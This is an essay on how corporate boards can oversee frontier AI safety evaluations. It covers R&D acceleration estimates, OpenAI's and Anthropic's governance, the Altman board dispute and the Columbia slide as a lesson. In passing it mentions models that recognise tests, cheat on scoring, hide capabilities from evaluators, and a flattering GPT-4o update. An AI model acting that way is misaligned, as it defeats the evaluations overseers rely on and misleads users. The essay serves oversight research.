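In the autumn of 2026 several estimates came close to that line. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi cites a figure of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. The figure in the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, was about 1.7. METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included models that the company hadn't released. The estimate from benchmark scores rose to 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overall, METR concluded that progress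 had roughly doubled, and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

The threshold of 2 lies well inside both ranges. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the benchmark index covers easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement. The choice of baseline alone could determine whether the increase reaches the threshold. If a model's score now rises 19 points a year, that is 1.9 times a baseline of 10 points, 1.6 times a baseline of 12, and 2.1 times a baseline of 9.

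Informed people read the evidence differently. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, thought in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Days earlier, Anthropic had written in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

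To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its directors can ask to see that evidence, but it might not settle much. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

Simple numbers could also mislead directors. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

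### Does weak science favour process oversight?

Someone might argue that the board should check that competent people ran the tests properly, but not judge the results. METR's staff evaluate models for a living, and they couldn't say whether Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or 270. A director with a few days to prepare would do no better, and might choose whichever figure suited the launch date.

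But the specialists are uncertain too. Deferring to experts makes sense when they know the answer. When they say they don't, the board needs to hear that, and it won't learn it from a report that staff followed the procedure. For Sol, the proper procedure gave 11.3 hours. For the novices, it gave "no significant difference", from a trial with a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubled effect. A director checking only the process would have found both pieces of work in good order and could have been falsely reassured.

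People who favour process oversight can respond by asking for a stricter procedure. A board could require every result to come with its interval, the figures under other reasonable scoring rules, and a list of known weaknesses. Hong and colleagues' paper and METR's post on Sol both include most of this. A director doesn't need to know biology to notice that the list is missing. A board paper with all three of Sol's figures would also have been far more useful than one with 11.3 alone.

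Asking for such a list is probably the easiest improvement most boards can make. But the list covers only known weaknesses, and management still has to act on a range that runs from routine to alarming.

Somebody therefore has to choose what the company does when test results are inconclusive. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Another company could have seen no proof of danger in the same results and released without the safeguards. The choice depends on who should bear the consequences of that uncertainty, and directors are as well placed to make it as the testing team.

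The cautious policy also has a drawback. If no available test could rule out a danger, the company will add the safeguards whatever the score. A board that adopts the policy should ask which result would lead it to relax the safeguards. If nobody can name one, the company could spend the testing money on the safeguards instead.

### Which questions can directors answer now?

| Question for management | Can directors answer it now? | What would have to improve |
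|---|---|---|
| Do procedures for testing exist? | Yes, from documents | Very little |
| Did staff follow them? | Mostly, from records and interviews | Scoring rules that staff write before the run, including rules for cheating |
| Could the tests have detected the danger? | Only when the answer is no | Harder and more realistic tasks, and a reliable way to tell when a model recognises a test |
| What do the results mean? | As a range, or by comparison with an earlier model | Larger trials on current models, and agreement on how much help is significant |
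| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Yes, if they judge the worst plausible reading | Narrower ranges, so that the worst reading isn't alarming every time |

A reviewer can often prove that a test couldn't have detected the danger, for instance by calculating that a trial had too few participants. Proving that a test would have caught every danger is far harder, because a model may have abilities that nobody managed to elicit. Directors should therefore give more weight to a reviewer's specific criticism than to a general assurance that the tests are sound.

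Better trials are possible, but they are slow. By a standard calculation, a trial like Hong and colleagues' would need about 400 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, more than five times as many as they had. Their participants finished in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February. With major releases about 110 days apart, a developer that waited for such a study would probably have replaced the model before the results came in. Unless testing gets much faster, directors will have to judge each new model partly on evidence about older ones.

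## What can directors learn from management's summaries?

OpenAI's directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from Twitter, according to Helen Toner, who was then on the board. A year later she was one of the four directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. She gave her reasons in a May 2024 interview, which appears in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes were working.

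Her complaint is a problem for people who favour process oversight. Directors are supposed to be able to check, without technical knowledge, whether a company is following its own procedures. Her board wanted to know this, but heard about the procedures mainly from the chief executive.

### Three approvals and a test in India

The most detailed example dates from the winter of 2022, when OpenAI had a joint safety committee with Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman told the board that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. She found out by asking for the documentation, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*,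 which reports on an investigation by The New Yorker.

Any director could have made that request, and it took no knowledge of AI to see that two approvals were missing. Asking for records lets a director check an executive's claim, but it wouldn't have helped with another lapse from the same period. Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman didn't tell the board, so directors didn't know there was a test to ask about. One director heard about it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended, according to Windows Central.

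Other executives had the same difficulty. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Mira Murati testified in 2026 that, when she was chief technology officer, Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she said no. Memos by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then a board member, describe what seems to be the same episode. When Murati checked with the general counsel, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression", according to Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report*.

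### OpenAI's reply

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said the company was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject. He didn't answer her specific claims. He pointed out that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's return, and he cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board had hired.

OpenAI published a summary of that review in March 2024. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, and that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". They also found that the directors were entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the lawyers, the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond.

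These findings contradict Toner less than Taylor's reply implies. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he tells them about safety procedures, without believing any product is dangerous. WilmerHale also concluded that the old board had stated its reasons accurately when it said Altman was not consistently candid. But this only establishes what the directors believed. The summary doesn't cover whether Altman had misinformed them about the approvals, or what else had damaged their trust. OpenAI released no written report, so the public knows the review only through the company's summary. Six people involved in the review said it seemed designed to limit transparency, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*.

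More evidence came out in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who had dismissed Altman, testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman mostly answered such accusations by asking to see the specific testimony or saying he wasn't aware of them, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. Murati said he was deceptive at times but that she had still wanted him to stay, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims concerned whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman had been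 honest with the board.

The accounts agree well enough to make it likely that directors were misinformed about at least one approval. Whether Altman meant to mislead them is much harder to establish. Toner herself said he could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any single case.

David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, made a clear case for process oversight at the trial. He was asked to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board can't accept this even if the model turns out to be safe. When OpenAI's lawyer objected that he knew nothing about AI technology, Schizer answered that he didn't need to. He was right about that, since anyone can see that skipping a required review and lying about it is wrong, but directors first have to find out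 that it happened.

### What the slide showed about the foam

A summary can also mislead when everyone involved is honest. The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) devoted part of its *Report* to a slide that engineers had used on 24 January, while the crew was still in orbit.

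The engineers had estimated the damage with Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater predicted that the foam could go all the way through a tile. But in earlier tests it had predicted more damage than occurred, so the engineers thought the result too pessimistic. The slide's title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", meaning that the formula tended to overestimate damage.

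A line near the bottom of the slide read "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database". Below it, in smaller type, the slide gave the volume of the foam that hit Columbia as 1,920 cubic inches, about 640 times the 3 cubic inches of the test piece. Crater's overestimates of damage from small pieces were very weak evidence that it would overestimate the damage from this one, so the last two lines undermined the slide's title.

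The investigators included Edward Tufte's analysis of the slide. Tufte, an expert on presenting data, counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", which referred to things as different as a small effect in a test and the 640-fold gap in size. The investigators thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realizing that it was about a threat to the astronauts' lives.

The managers running the mission got even less detail. One official who had attended the engineers' briefing gave them a spoken summary the same day. He mentioned some uncertainty about the size of the foam and where it had hit, but concluded that nobody had found a danger to the flight. The gap between the test and the flight didn't come up.

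A director with no engineering knowledge could have divided 1,920 by 3 and asked why the title was so reassuring. She would still have needed an engineer to explain what the answer meant, and she probably wouldn't have noticed that the whole analysis was about tiles. The foam had hit the front edge of the wing, which had reinforced carbon panels instead. Months later, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at one of those panels, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

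The slide looks worse in hindsight than it did then, because shuttles had lost foam on many flights and come home safely. The managers who misjudged the danger also knew far more about shuttles than most directors know about AI. A board that received only the 11-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would be in a similar position to those managers, but without the warning at the bottom of the slide.

### What can a director check for herself?

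Some of what management tells a board can be checked by anyone with access to the records. The rest needs a specialist.

| What management tells the board | What any director can check | What needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| "Staff completed every required test." | The list of required tests against dated logs, including any late or skipped | Whether the list covers the danger |
| "The safety committee approved the release." | The minutes, the date, who was there and any conditions | Whether the committee's reasons were good |
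| "Testers used full elicitation." | The number of attempts, the tools and the hours, compared with the written procedure | Whether more effort would have brought out more ability |
| "The score is below the threshold." | Whether the scoring rule and the threshold date from before the run | Whether the score measures the danger |
| "Nobody raised a serious objection." | Who was asked, and what they wrote | Whether an objection is right |

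Directors who see only management's summaries can neither check whether the evaluations were properly done nor judge the results. Process oversight is easier to fix, because directors can read the records in the middle column themselves or have an assistant read them. To judge the evidence in the right-hand column, they need someone who can interpret it and doesn't report to the executives who want the release.

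Directors don't need to check every record. Suppose in one year management reports 30 approvals to the board, and 3 of them never happened. A director who picks 5 at random and asks for the minutes has a 43 per cent chance of finding at least one of the false ones. If she picks 10, the chance is 72 per cent. Managers who know she does this also have a reason to be careful with the other 20. This method doesn't catch omissions like the Indian test, which would never have been on the list.

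### Full reports, with the objections attached

Boards could ask for the testers' complete report as well as management's summary. The Columbia shuttle accident investigators would probably approve, since they criticized NASA's habit of using briefing slides in place of technical papers. A full report contains both the dates and records a director needs to check how the evaluations were done and the raw results a specialist needs to judge what they found.

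But directors may not use detailed information even when they have it. Clovis's directors allegedly had detailed trial data at every meeting and still didn't object to the response rate. If a board receives a hundred pages a few days before a vote, they will mostly go unread unless a director or adviser has the job of reading them.

Internal objections are shorter and easier to understand. Management could attach every written objection to the board paper in the objector's own words, with its reply. A director could then see at once that two senior testers opposed a release, even if she couldn't follow their reasoning.

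NASA did something like this after the accident. Before a shuttle launch in 2006, its chief engineer and its head of safety put on record that they opposed launching because they still worried about foam. They accepted that the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, weighed their arguments himself and decided to launch, a substantive judgement that no procedure could have made for him. The shuttle's safe return doesn't show that he was right, but unlike the managers in 2003, he knew about the objections before he decided.

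Attaching objections to a summary only helps if people write them down and send them. During Columbia's last flight, the engineer Rodney Rocha wanted pictures of the damaged wing while the shuttle was in orbit. After managers dropped the request, he wrote an email warning that the damage could pose grave hazards, but he never sent it.

### Letting staff talk to directors

Of these remedies, only direct contact with staff could have revealed the test in India, and an employee did reveal it, by chance. Two OpenAI executives later told directors about their own experiences with Altman and sent them screenshots and documents. These cases are some evidence that contact with staff gets information to a board.

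Private reports to directors also have weaknesses. Toner said that employees were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics, and that the two executives later played down what they had told the board. She had an interest in defending the dismissal, but people often stay silent for fear of retaliation. Private reports can also be one-sided, which may be why WilmerHale criticized the old board for acting without a full inquiry.

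Along with the results of the review, OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline similar to the channel that SB 53 now requires. These channels suit process oversight best, because an employee who knows that someone skipped a test has a clear fact to report. A tester who feels that a model is slightly off, as some did with GPT-4o, is unlikely to call a hotline. Directors would be more likely to hear such concerns in regular conversations with testers, but those take more of the directors' time.

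### Advisers and private meetings

An adviser hired by the board mainly helps with substantive oversight, because she can work through the right-hand column of the table. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February rating for automated research shows that outside review can work. Without it, a director would have had little reason to question the rating. But METR wasn't working for Anthropic's board, and it needed approval from OpenAI's staff for its post on Sol. A board would want its adviser to have a right to see raw results and to report to the board without anyone else's approval.

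Who funds the adviser also matters. The Columbia investigators found that the shuttle's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding, and recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs. The equivalent at an AI developer would be an adviser whose fee and contract the safety committee controls, as an audit committee controls the auditor's.

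Directors can also meet the company's own evaluators without managers present. Such meetings take little effort, but their record is discouraging. Enron's audit committee could speak to its auditor alone, yet the committee's chairman recalled the auditor expressing comfort. Evaluators who want to keep their jobs may be just as reassuring, particularly if directors ask only whether they have any concerns.

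More specific questions would probably get better answers. A director could ask the evaluator which test she trusts least, what she would do with another month, whether anyone changed her draft before it reached the board, and what result would have made her oppose the release. The director needs no training in AI to ask these questions, and can check the answer about the draft against the earlier version. If the evaluator says a particular test is too weak to rely on, the director knows that something is wrong with the summary, but still has to decide whether to hold the release.

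## How do the main developers divide the two roles?

A director who learns that a test is too weak to rely on can hold up a release only if her company gives her the power to. At OpenAI, a committee of directors can stop a launch. At Anthropic, two executives normally decide on releases and tell the board afterwards. The published safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI barely mention directors.

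### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's dismissal and return. The committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, beginning with a 90-day review of the company's processes and safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). Its nine original members were four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Six of the nine therefore worked for the company they were reviewing.

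That September the board made it an independent oversight committee. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were the chief executive of the website Quora, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command, and a former general counsel of Sony.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gives the board's Safety and Security Committee both roles. The committee oversees the processes behind model development and release, and it approves the framework that sets the launch criteria. Managers also brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and along with the full board it can delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns. For o1, the committee reviewed both the criteria OpenAI used to judge whether the model was fit to launch and the evaluation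 results.

A lot depends on what counts as a major release. The flattering GPT-4o update, for example, may never have reached the committee.

### What the attorneys general required

In October 2025 OpenAI changed its structure so that it could raise money more easily. The business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had a say because she represents the people whom a Delaware nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained a set of commitments in return for not objecting. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists these among them:

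- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the company it oversees.
- The committee oversees and reviews OpenAI's safety and security "processes and practices".
- It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to make sure that highly capable AI benefits everyone. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
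- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

The stated task of OpenAI's committee sounds like process oversight, but its power to halt a release goes beyond that. In the invented example, the committee could stop the model because of the 57 on test C, even though the average was below the threshold. To do so, its members would have to decide for themselves what the 57 meant.

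The terms allow this kind of judgement but don't require it, so a committee that reviewed procedures and never questioned a result would probably still comply.

An ordinary Delaware director may weigh the revenue lost in a two-month delay against the risk of harm, but the rule about the mission bars an OpenAI director from counting that revenue. The rule doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's mission includes spreading the benefits of AI, so a director could reasonably think that delaying a model that helps doctors also works against the mission.

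Like shareholders, the attorneys general of Delaware and California can hold these directors to account. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), they could in principle intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's offices at least quarterly, and members of one of the Foundation's board committees twice a year. This partly answers the complaint that the people at risk have no say over a developer's directors, since voters in both states elect their attorneys general.

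Not For Private Gain, which had opposed OpenAI's original plan, calls the result a substantial improvement but sees several weaknesses. The terms don't fully define the committee's powers, which apparently depend in part on an unpublished document from September 2024. When the restructuring took effect, the two boards had the same members except for Kolter. A director who sits on both is supposed to judge a release without considering the revenue plan he approved in another meeting.

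The Foundation also has money at stake. It owned about 26 per cent of the company, worth some $130 billion, and will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee towards speed.

### Has the committee ever stopped a model?

A few days after the deal, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported an interview in which Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. He also said the terms largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

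Kolter's "request" is weaker than the attorneys general's "require", though he may not have chosen the word carefully. His silence leaves outsiders unable to judge how the committee works. If managers who expect an objection fix problems before a model reaches the committee, it might never need to stop anything, but a committee that trusted every briefing would also never stop anything.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff. Without its own staff, the committee would depend on management's briefings, which OpenAI's previous board found could be unreliable.

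The committee gained another technical member in 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded a nonprofit that works on it. Like Kolter, he will sit on the Foundation's board without a vote on the company's board, where he will be an observer. The attorneys general had asked for at least two such directors within a year.

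Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. He will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. The recusal must apply to his government work, since the committee deals only with OpenAI. The government therefore loses one of its most experienced model evaluators, but the recusal should also keep him from judging OpenAI's rivals while he helps to oversee OpenAI.

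His appointment makes substantive oversight more feasible, because at least two members of OpenAI's committee can now understand an evaluation report without help. Agrawal and Chadha's study of company accounts offers some evidence that such expertise matters more than independence.

### Who decides first at OpenAI?

The committee is the last of several groups to look at a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the decision rules in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Under these rules, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees, then judges how much risk remains and recommends what to do. Executives make the decision, and can do so without the panel.

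Under the same framework, the board's committee has "visibility into processes", can demand reports and can review decisions. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. So employees judge the substance first, then executives, and directors do so only if they choose to.

This makes the committee's power a veto, so the release goes ahead if its members do nothing. Under a rule that requires directors to approve a release, the release waits until they do.

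### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out four steps for a Risk Report:

1. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees look for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about developing and releasing models.
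4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The Trust is a separate body that can elect most of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors, according to Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic's executives therefore decide what the results mean and whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which are the two hardest questions. The directors at least receive the internal criticism with the report, so they can see who disagreed. They could still order the chief executive to hold back a model, but only after he had made his decision.

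Directors might also hear about a new model late. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model, and a report covers the models in use on a date up to 30 days before it appears. If a model is released the day after that date, the first report covering it could come about seven months later. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis if it judges a new public model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the duty to notify the board applies only to Risk Reports. Directors may well learn about a launch much sooner in the ordinary course of business.

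The earlier version, which Stelling and colleagues assessed, was stricter on timing because the Trust received Anthropic's decision to deploy a model, and the evidence behind it, before deployment.

Anthropic's board once had a larger role in testing. In October 2024 the company stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and began asking staff to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to keep approving them beforehand. This is a fair objection to directors choosing tests, but the change also removed a task that would have made them ask what each test was for.

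### When Anthropic's board must approve

Anthropic's board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models would pose similar dangers anyway.

Suppose a terrorist group has a 0.2 per cent chance of carrying out an attack without AI, and a 1 per cent chance with any one of five similar models. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would not reduce the risk, yet together the five have made an attack five times as likely. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors' models could lower standards across the industry.

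In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its earlier commitment to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. It reasoned that a careful company that pauses alone could leave the field to careless ones. Whether a company should add its model to a danger that others have already created is a value judgement, and Anthropic assigns that judgement to directors and trustees as well as executives. Its policy requires their explicit approval, so they can't approve by staying silent, as OpenAI's committee could.

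The trigger for a vote is the weak point because the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the comparison with competitors plays a "major" role. The executives who make the original decision will presumably judge that as well, and they could avoid a vote by justifying the decision on other grounds. A trustee who suspected this could ask for an outside review.

### Two kinds of outside review

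Anthropic uses two different outside reviews, which match the two roles quite closely.

| | Annual procedural review | External review of a Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer asks | Did Anthropic keep its main procedural commitments? | Is the reasoning sound, and does the reviewer disagree with the conclusions? |
| When it happens | About once a year | When the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks |
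| Who does it | A third party that Anthropic commissions | Experts with no financial interest in Anthropic, whom the Trust approves |
| What the public sees | The policy doesn't require publication | Normally a written report, although a review at the Trust's request can be private |

The annual review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic would pass if staff drafted a Risk Report on time, collected feedback and sent the report to the board, even if the rating in it was wrong. METR's criticism of the February rating for automated research was about substance.

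External review under version 3.4 is in some ways stronger than what the industry offered a year earlier. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies in their study zero on whether they promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Anthropic now promises not to restrict what its reviewers publish, including their concerns about its conduct, except for confidential information.

A reviewer's disagreement doesn't stop a release. Reviewers also receive the report up to a week after the directors do and have 30 days to comment, so the board could have management's case for more than a month before it sees an independent review. Anthropic wants to reverse that order eventually. It calls external review an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

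In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the added transparency of Risk Reports but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting. It also thinks a company is better off admitting its limits than retaining commitments it won't follow.

### Four lapses

Anthropic disclosed four lapses in its October 2024 review. Two were the late evaluations and the missing elicitation techniques. In the third, staff replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing how well a model works on its own, without changing the policy. Anthropic believed the new tests were better and the rule ambiguous. The fourth concerned the policy's call for a safety margin below each threshold, large enough to cover a sixfold scaling-up of the model. In one domain, staff hadn't designed their tests to show this margin. Anthropic said it couldn't confidently predict such a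 margin with its techniques.

In three of the four cases, the company responded partly by changing the rule. It lengthened the interval between evaluations, removed the ambiguity about the tasks, and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Each change may have been sensible, but a company can also improve its compliance record by loosening its rules, and a reviewer who checks only compliance would count that as progress.

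The board has to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust. When staff break a rule and management proposes to relax it, directors have to decide whether the rule was bad or the staff were careless, so even a board that wants to look only at process has to answer a question of substance.

Since then Anthropic has added regular reports to the board. Directors get a quarterly update on suspected breaches, whether or not the company has substantiated them, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that materially affects safety. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director receives it.

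Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses California's SB 53 through separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. A director therefore can't assume that breaching the policy breaks that law, or that complying with the policy satisfies it.

### The share-sale filing

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October. The filing discloses a board safety and risk committee. The committee's two members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report.

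Narasimhan's company runs clinical trials, so he presumably knows how outside monitors can stop a trial. But version 3.4 of the safety policy assigns duties to the full board and the Trust but none to a safety committee. Unless Anthropic changes that, the committee's influence over a release will depend on what the full board delegates to it.

According to the filing, the Trust can't directly dismiss a chief executive who releases models too readily, but it can elect and remove the directors who hold a majority of seats (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Anthropic's seven co-founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, and that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

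The Trust's membership gives some support to that view. The trustees include the economist and former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Stubbs can interpret a confidence interval, but judging whether a model has hidden its abilities is a different skill. The Trust's power to order an external review, which Anthropic added in April 2026, may therefore matter more than its members' expertise.

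### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another did it for everything else, and two more then checked the scores for consistency.

The researchers scored each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for a full and exemplary commitment. A partial commitment with few details got 25 per cent. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance within four areas and counted the areas equally. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent in the four areas, an average of about 34 and the highest of the twelve developers. Overall, OpenAI scored 33, Meta 21, Google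 DeepMind 20 and xAI 16.

These are some of the scores for governance, in percentages:

| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee that oversees risk | 90 | 25 | 10 or less | 10 or less | 10 or less |
| Another oversight body besides the board | 0 | 75 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Executive in charge of risk | 0 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead | 75 | 75 | At least 50 | 75 | 10 |
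| Internal audit | 0 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Outside audit | 50 | 75 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Governance as a whole | 35 | 49 | 12 | 15 | 16 |

The scores measure what companies promise in one document. A company with good internal practices but a vague framework would score badly, and one that broke its promises could score well. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they checked whether a process existed, not whether it was good, so their study has the same limit as process oversight.

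Anthropic's scores are also out of date, because they apply to version 2.2 of its policy. Later versions added the rule on board approval and the Trust's power over external reviews, but loosened the timing of notification. Anthropic might raise its 25 per cent score by writing the new board committee into the policy.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, shows that a high score in the first row can accompany a weak framework. It scored 90 per cent there, level with OpenAI, because its framework leaves final decisions to the board or its risk management committee. This gives its directors a more substantive role than those at OpenAI or Anthropic. But the framework does little to define the evidence they would use, and Naver scored only 7 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk and 10 per cent overall.

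### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to it, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether these advise or oversee. The directors of its parent company, Alphabet, also oversee a huge advertising business, so it matters a good deal which body reviews the framework. DeepMind did better on choosing what to test for. It was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four dangers the researchers looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research.

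Meta's framework has clear criteria for releasing a model and describes specific ways an attacker could misuse one. Directors could use these descriptions to ask whether a test resembles the attack it is meant to represent. But the framework mentions only a leadership team for the release decision and has no internal audit. It provides for outside experts "where relevant" but does not commit Meta to an independent audit. Other assessments, which also consider research and individual model reports, rate Meta well below Google DeepMind.

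At xAI, even process oversight would be difficult. The company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but it removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft thresholds in tests of hacking ability. xAI had also promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on its tests. A director with a checklist could have caught the missing report, but once xAI removed the thresholds, she had none to check the scores against.

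None of these three frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues assessed them, provides for the independent board committee that the White House Accord calls for.

The last table shows who answers each of the five questions under the published rules, though directors may do more in practice. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI reflect their frameworks as of 2025.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
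|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do procedures for testing exist? | The board's safety committee reviews them | The board approves changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust | Unnamed governance bodies review changes | No clear role for the board | No clear role for the board |
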